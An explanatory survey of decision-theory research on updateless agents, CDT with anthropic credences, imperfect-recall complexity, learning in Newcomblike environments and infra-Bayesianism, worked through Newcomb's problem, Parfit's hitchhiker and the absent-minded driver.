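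In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto accepts that an agent should be updateless if all it wants is to maximize expected value under a given prior. But Soto suspects that in complex environments updateless agents do worse on average, because they may be stuck with bad priors and coordinate badly with others. An updateless agent can always adopt the policy of updating if that looks best from the start, but this doesn't remove the worry about bad priors, because the agent relies on its prior to recognize when updating would be best.

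The case for some compromise is clearer if Omega returns every week and uses the same digit of pi each time. An agent that keeps its original 50% probability pays $100 a week forever, long after it has proved that the digit is even. In 2019, Demski still thought it wise to be updateless about empirical facts and doubted that it made sense for logical ones, but he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently.

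The most recent proposals are attempts to find a middle ground between updating and not updating. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a summary Demski last edited in May 2026, describes an approach that allows some changes in the agent's probabilities without a full update on the evidence. It lists posts from 2023 and 2024 and Demski's *Geometric UDT* of November 2025, which he presents as the first concrete proposal after an essay that mainly gave the motivation.

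Geometric UDT treats the choice of a policy as a negotiation between hypotheses. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and takes the policy of ordinary updating as the fallback. It calculates how much each alternative policy would gain over the fallback under each hypothesis, then chooses the policy with the largest product of gains. In a single logical mugging, the result seems to depend on how the agent divides its prior. If "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" are separate hypotheses, an agent that pays loses $100 under the first, so there is no trade and the agent refuses. If one hypothesis covers both, the expected gain from paying is $4,950 and the agent pays. The rule therefore makes the agent less willing to sacrifice everything to a possibility it has since ruled out, but someone has to decide how to divide the prior.

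In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, Demski acknowledged a weakness. If no policy benefits both of two hypotheses, the product can never be positive. The agent is then indifferent between the fallback and policies that would help all the other hypotheses without harming these two. He thought this could probably be improved.

In 2025 Demski and two co-authors addressed reflective consistency more directly. They sketched results for several versions of UDT on which properties agents would preserve as they modify themselves.

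In all these problems, the payoffs depend on a mathematical fact that the agent does not know at the start but might work out before it acts, such as a digit of pi, the output of a weaker predictor, or whether two programs give the same answer. A tree can include the discovery of such a fact only by treating it as an observation, and someone has to assign the fact a probability and specify what would happen in the branch that logic rules out. The usual versions of Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker specify how the prediction depends on the agent's policy, and no calculation the agent could perform would give it a reason to revise that dependence.

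## Approaches that infer or learn the structure

An agent without a labelled tree may still reach the right answer by forming beliefs about where it is in the problem, or by learning from experience how the world responds to its policy. Most theories built on these ideas do not assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

### Doubt about which instance one is

A follower of CDT who suspects that the driver is simulating him has a causal reason to pay her, and the same argument works in Newcomb's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box B if the agent is the simulation, and costs $1,000 if the agent is real. One-boxing is therefore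 better in expectation by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500. It remains better as long as the probability of being the simulation is above 1/1,001.

The argument requires the simulated agent to care about the real agent's money. If it cares only about what it will receive itself, it gains nothing from filling the real box, so CDT gives it no reason to take one box.

It also seems to require a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even when nobody literally simulates the agent, since whether something counts as "me" should depend only on how it behaves. This is harder to believe when the predictor is a driver who glances at a face, because nothing in her head has to resemble a hitchhiker looking at a city.

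Here the agent determines either the prediction or the act, without knowing which, whereas in FDT one output determines both.

With a less reliable predictor, there is more than one way to assign the credences. In an example by Cooper and colleagues, the predictor is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin, fills box B at random after heads, and simulates the agent after tails. Halving keeps the credence in each side of the coin at 1/2 and splits the tails half equally between the simulation and the real agent, so the agent is the simulation with probability 1/4. Thirding, named after its answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, weights each position by the expected number of instances of the agent in it. The three positions (real after heads, real after tails, simulated after tails) are equally common, so each gets 1/3. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff either way, by $249,250 with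 halving and about $332,667 with thirding.

### A test that the best policy passes

The choice between these rules does matter for the absent-minded driver, who plans to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection. Thirding gives him the same credences that Piccione and Rubinstein's driver had, 0.6 for the first intersection and 0.4 for the second. A CDT driver then considers changing what he does at this intersection only:

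- Exiting pays 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, for an expected 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing at the first intersection takes him to the second, where his plan is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing at the second pays 1. The expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver wanted to switch to 1/3 because he was choosing one new probability for both the current intersection and any later one.

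With halving, the CDT driver would abandon the plan. One-third of trips end at the first exit, and halving splits the other two-thirds evenly between the two intersections, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and exiting 4/3. Halving does suit EDT. An EDT driver supposes that he does the same at both intersections. If he divides each trip's probability among its intersections, the divisions cancel in the sum, and, as Caspar Oesterheld pointed out, he gets the same expected payoff he calculated in the bar.

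Jessica Taylor proved the general result for CDT in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for thirding. A memoryless Cartesian environment consists of states, actions, observations and a rule for how the current state and action lead to the next state. The agent acts repeatedly, sees only its current observation and remembers nothing. Opaque and transparent versions of Newcomb's problem fit this description if the predictor runs a copy of the agent, and so does counterfactual mugging. One reader noted that Piccione and Rubinstein's 1997 paper already contains the result.

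The driver's numbers show how the proof works. Suppose he continues with probability *p* and considers raising it slightly. At the first intersection, continuing instead of exiting gains 4 − 3p. At the second, which he reaches with probability *p*, it loses 3. Weighting each gain by how often he gets there, the total is

(4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p

This is the slope of his expected payoff as calculated at the bar. Thirding uses the same weights, scaled to add up to 1, so CDT with thirding favours continuing exactly when the slope is positive. At the best policy no small change can raise the payoff, so CDT does not favour changing it.

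The converse fails, because a policy can be bad even when no small change would improve it. In a variant from the comments on Demski's *CDT EDT UDT*, the first exit is worth 1, the second 0 and the motel 2. A driver who always continues gets 2. But if his policy is always to exit, he is sure that he is at the first intersection, and expects that if he continued he would exit at the second and get 0. So he exits and gets 1, which the commenter thought "just obviously crazy". Dai accordingly ranked the theories by how well they coordinate an agent's instances. CDT with thirding cannot coordinate even instances that see the same thing. EDT with halving can coordinate those, but not instances that see different things, and UDT can do more than either.

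Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker do not have this difficulty when the prediction is a single simulation. In the simulation tree for Newcomb's problem, the expected payoff rises by 999,000 per unit of *p* from any starting point, so only certain one-boxing passes the test. The hitchhiker's payoff also rises up to *p* = 1 at the standard price. A hitchhiker whose policy is to refuse would conclude on seeing the city that he was in the simulation, and would then want to pay.

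Demski valued this approach partly because it avoids Bensinger's problem of evaluating an action the agent knows it won't take. If an agent faces a perfect predictor and transparent boxes, and treats seeing a full box B as certain proof that the box is full, then two-boxing has probability 0 and the problem returns. An agent that might be in the simulation can see a full box, doubt that it is really full, and give both actions a positive probability, so it can be uncertain about whether it is in the simulation instead of about its own program's output. Demski no longer endorses the research direction of that post, though he stands by most of its specific observations.

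The boundary between agent and world is still given. Taylor says that someone must identify the predictor's simulation as a copy of the agent before the theorem applies, and she was unsure how to extend the analysis to cases such as Agent Simulates Predictor.

### Predictors that are not copies

Cooper and colleagues ask how far the argument applies when the predictor does something more complicated than running the agent once. Their decision problems contain "dependants", parts of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A dependence function F gives each dependant's policy for every policy the agent might have. For an exact copy of an agent with policy p, F(p) = p.

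In their main example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma after a bank robbery. Theodora takes a drug that prevents her from forming memories, and has to choose on two separate awakenings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability

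F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This looks nothing like a copy, but Dorothea can imagine that Theodora simulates her three times, takes the majority answer, and follows it with probability 5/6. The formula is the same. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so thirding gives her credence 6/7 in being a simulation.

CDT now accepts three policies: always defecting, worth about 2.08; cooperating with probability of about 0.36, worth about 1.68; and cooperating with probability of about 0.88, worth about 2.19. The third is the ex ante optimum, and the second is the worst policy available. CDT accepts the worst policy because the expected payoff is flat at its minimum as well as at its maximum.

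A simulation model of this kind exists only if F is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's actions that one can write without negative coefficients. In a second version of the example, F contains a square root, and no fixed number of simulations reproduces it. Cooper and colleagues offer three ways round this:

- If F is continuous, the agent can use a series of models with more and more simulations. Some series of policies that CDT accepts in these models then approaches the ex ante optimum.
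- If F is differentiable, the agent can use a model that is accurate only for small changes to its current policy. CDT never considers larger changes, so this is enough.
- Also if F is differentiable, the agent can drop the simulations and give each dependant a weight that reflects how it responds to a small change in policy. Its credence in being that dependant is proportional to the weight times the expected number of times the dependant acts. They call this "Generalised Generalised Thirding".

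In the last two cases, CDT accepts a policy exactly when no small change improves it to first order. The ex ante optimum always meets this condition.

It is doubtful that these credences are beliefs about anything. Adding a simulation whose result Theodora ignores raises Dorothea's credence in being simulated but doesn't change which policies CDT accepts. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies. If a predictor really runs simulations, their number is a fact that an agent could be wrong about. Otherwise, the weights seem to be a way of expressing the slope of the expected payoff as credences.

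The method also requires each dependant to randomize afresh every time it acts, and Cooper and colleagues show that they cannot drop this assumption. They also prove that for some discontinuous F, CDT with any reasonable rule for self-locating belief will reject the only optimal policy. A reasonable rule, in their sense, assigns some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to situations that cannot occur. Nozick's predictor, who leaves box B empty for anybody who randomizes, responds discontinuously, so none of the positive theorems covers him.

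F itself is given throughout. It plays the role that the probability *w* played when the predictor ran an unfamiliar program, and an agent that does not know whether the predictor's program matches its own does not know F.

### The cost of finding the policy

Even when the tree is complete, an agent with limited time may have to accept a policy that merely passes the CDT test. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, show that the policies CDT accepts with thirding are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the expected payoff. At these points, no small permitted change gives a first-order improvement, and standard methods of constrained optimization search for them. Every ex ante optimum passes the EDT test with halving, and every policy that passes that test also passes the CDT test.

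Finding the optimum remains NP-hard even in a tree of depth 3 with a single information set. Finding a policy that passes the CDT test to very high precision is complete for a class called CLS, at least when it is easy to compute a lower bound on how often the player visits any information set she reaches. CLS contains problems that a continuous local search is sure to solve eventually, though nobody knows a fast method for all of them. For coarser approximations, the 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues lists the CDT problem as solvable in polynomial time. But finding the best policy that passes the test is again NP-hard.

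*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms on 61 problems of three types. In the simulation problems, a tester may run an agent several times and deploys it only if it behaves well in every run. In the second type, an agent looks for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, but forgets the unsuitable ones it has examined. The remaining problems are random trees. The paper compares the payoff each algorithm reached and how quickly it came close to a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point.

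Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the optimum if it finishes, finished on 28% of the problems. Gradient descent converged on 72% of them. A variant of regret matching, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, converged on 90%. It reached the best payoff found by any method on 70.5% of the problems, compared with 44% for gradient descent. In the selected results where Gurobi finished, the local methods also found the optimum, but they are not guaranteed to. The researchers constructed an example in which all their local methods end up arbitrarily far below the optimum.

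The benchmark tests how well an algorithm solves a tree it is given, with the agent's nodes and information sets already specified.

### Learning from repeated predictions

If the agent meets the predictor many times, it might learn how the contents of box B vary with its choices, and so not need a tree. An obvious method is to record the average payoff of each action and favour the action with the higher average. Reinforcement learning researchers call such learners value-based.

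In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied value-based learners in environments where payoffs may depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, which is one that takes only actions that are best given that the learner follows that policy. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some environments the learner normally cannot settle on it. In others, it cannot settle on any optimal policy.

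In Newcomb's problem, such a learner runs into the same trouble as an agent that explores at random, if the predictor knows its habits but cannot foresee each act. Suppose she fills box B with the probability *p* that the learner one-boxes. The averages are:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: 1,000,000p + 1,000

At every *p*, two-boxing earns $1,000 more on average than one-boxing. A learner that starts by one-boxing 99% of the time finds that its occasional two-boxing pays better, does more of it, and ends up with $1,000 a round. Each average is accurate, but comparing them doesn't show that both fall as *p* falls.

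The simulation tree has the same expected payoffs, but a CDT agent with thirding would take one box in it because the agent considers that it may be choosing inside the simulation. The learner's data come only from the real room, so it would have to compare periods in which it followed different policies to discover the value of one-boxing.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which they began publishing in 2020, evaluates whole policies from the start. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses that each describe its environment completely, and the usual guarantees about its learning assume that one of these hypotheses is true. This assumption, called realizability, is implausible for an agent inside its world, because a complete description would have to include the agent. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that an agent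 reasoning about itself cannot have a perfect model of itself, and that she hoped to use infra-Bayesianism to understand agents that are part of their environment.

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions. Under such a hypothesis, the true distribution is in the set but could be any member of it. The agent scores each policy by its lowest expected utility across the set and picks the policy with the highest score.

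A predictor doesn't fit easily into such a set, because an ordinary environment responds to actions and the predictor responds to the policy. Kosoy and Appel's solution is called the Nirvana trick. They replace the predictor with several environments, one for each prediction she might make, and each with that prediction fixed. If the agent ever does something that contradicts the prediction, it goes to "Nirvana" and gets infinite utility. Since the agent looks only at the worst case, environments that lead to Nirvana drop out:

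| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | Nirvana | 1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The agent takes one box. An EDT agent that gave no credence to wrong predictions would do the same, but the two differ in counterfactual mugging. If Omega predicts payment, a policy of paying is worth 4,950, as in the tree. If Omega predicts refusal, paying leads to Nirvana after tails. The worst case is therefore 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing. The agent still pays after seeing tails because the infra-Bayesian update rule records the value, in each environment, of the branches that did not occur. That value is 5,000 in the environment where Omega predicted payment.

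The trick can fail in Parfit's hitchhiker, depending on whether the driver ever rescues someone she expects to refuse. If she is right 99% of the time, the trick works, and the worst cases are the familiar 989,010 for paying and 10,000 for refusing. When she wrongly predicts that a payer will refuse, she still rescues him 1% of the time, and he reaches Nirvana by paying. But if she never rescues anyone she expects to refuse, a payer whom she takes for a refuser dies in the desert without a chance to contradict her. The worst case for paying is then 0, the same as for refusing, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

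The more recent post *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces ordinary environments with "semi-environments", in which the probabilities of the possible observations may add up to less than 1. The agent counts losses instead of gains, and missing probability adds no loss, so a contradicted prediction is harmless, as it was with Nirvana. When the agent plays the same problem repeatedly, every wrong prediction that would make it do worse than the optimum also removes a fixed share of the remaining probability. The effect of such predictions on the average loss therefore approaches zero over many rounds.

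This result requires a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, a policy must do as well as the best policy if everything that happens under it is also compatible with following the best one. The infallible driver violates this condition, since a refuser's death in the desert is compatible with a policy of paying. A driver who mistakenly rescues refusers, even if only rarely, satisfies it, because some refusers then reach the city and don't pay, which is incompatible with a policy of paying.

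*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested a learning agent on Newcomb's problem, with $10 in the opaque box instead of $1 million. The predictor has access to the agent's probability *p* of one-boxing. If the predictor's accuracy is *a*, it predicts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a), so its prediction is independent of the agent's policy at a = 0.5 and it predicts one-boxing with probability *p* at a = 1. A learner that only averages the payoffs of its actions fails against this kind of predictor. The infra-Bayesian agent consistently found the best policy at the accuracies tested.

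A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked why one should not combine ordinary Bayesian beliefs with UDT, which also gives good answers to these problems. The reply was that the main advantage of infra-Bayesianism is that it does not require realizability. That is a reason to want the theory for agents in a large and unfamiliar world, but Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker give no independent support for it, because an agent can write down every relevant possibility in both. The agent in infra-Bayesian models also still receives observations and sends actions through a fixed channel, and it needs a hypothesis in which its policy can affect what happens elsewhere.

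### Which programs the world is running

In infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021), Kosoy attempts to remove the fixed channel. A hypothesis relates the outputs of programs to the state of the physical world, and a construction called the bridge transform derives from that relation which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output would have required a different physical state. By this criterion, a working calculator that displays the millionth digit of pi computes that digit, but a rock does not, because it would be the same whatever the digit was.

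In Newcomb's problem, the agent's program S would count as running in both the predictor's computer and the agent's body if the agent's hypothesis relates both to S's output in the right way, so nobody has to label the nodes. Utilities depend on which programs run and what they output, so the agent can also care about things it will never observe.

This approach comes close to what Dai wanted in 2009, but it still involves logical uncertainty. A hypothesis must allow for several outputs of the same program, although the program's code rules out all but one. Kosoy represents that ignorance with sets of distributions, whereas Dai used a single distribution from his mathematical intuition subroutine. The agent must also know its own source code.

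The theory partly answers MacAskill, who doubted that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. Given a hypothesis, the bridge transform determines whether the US economy is running the agent's program. Two agents with different hypotheses could still disagree about this, so the problem becomes how to choose the hypotheses and how the agent learns which of them to trust.

It also restricts what an agent can want. Under what Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle, an agent can never consider the world worse for running one more program. Someone who thinks a life of pure suffering is worse than no life could not express that preference directly in the theory.
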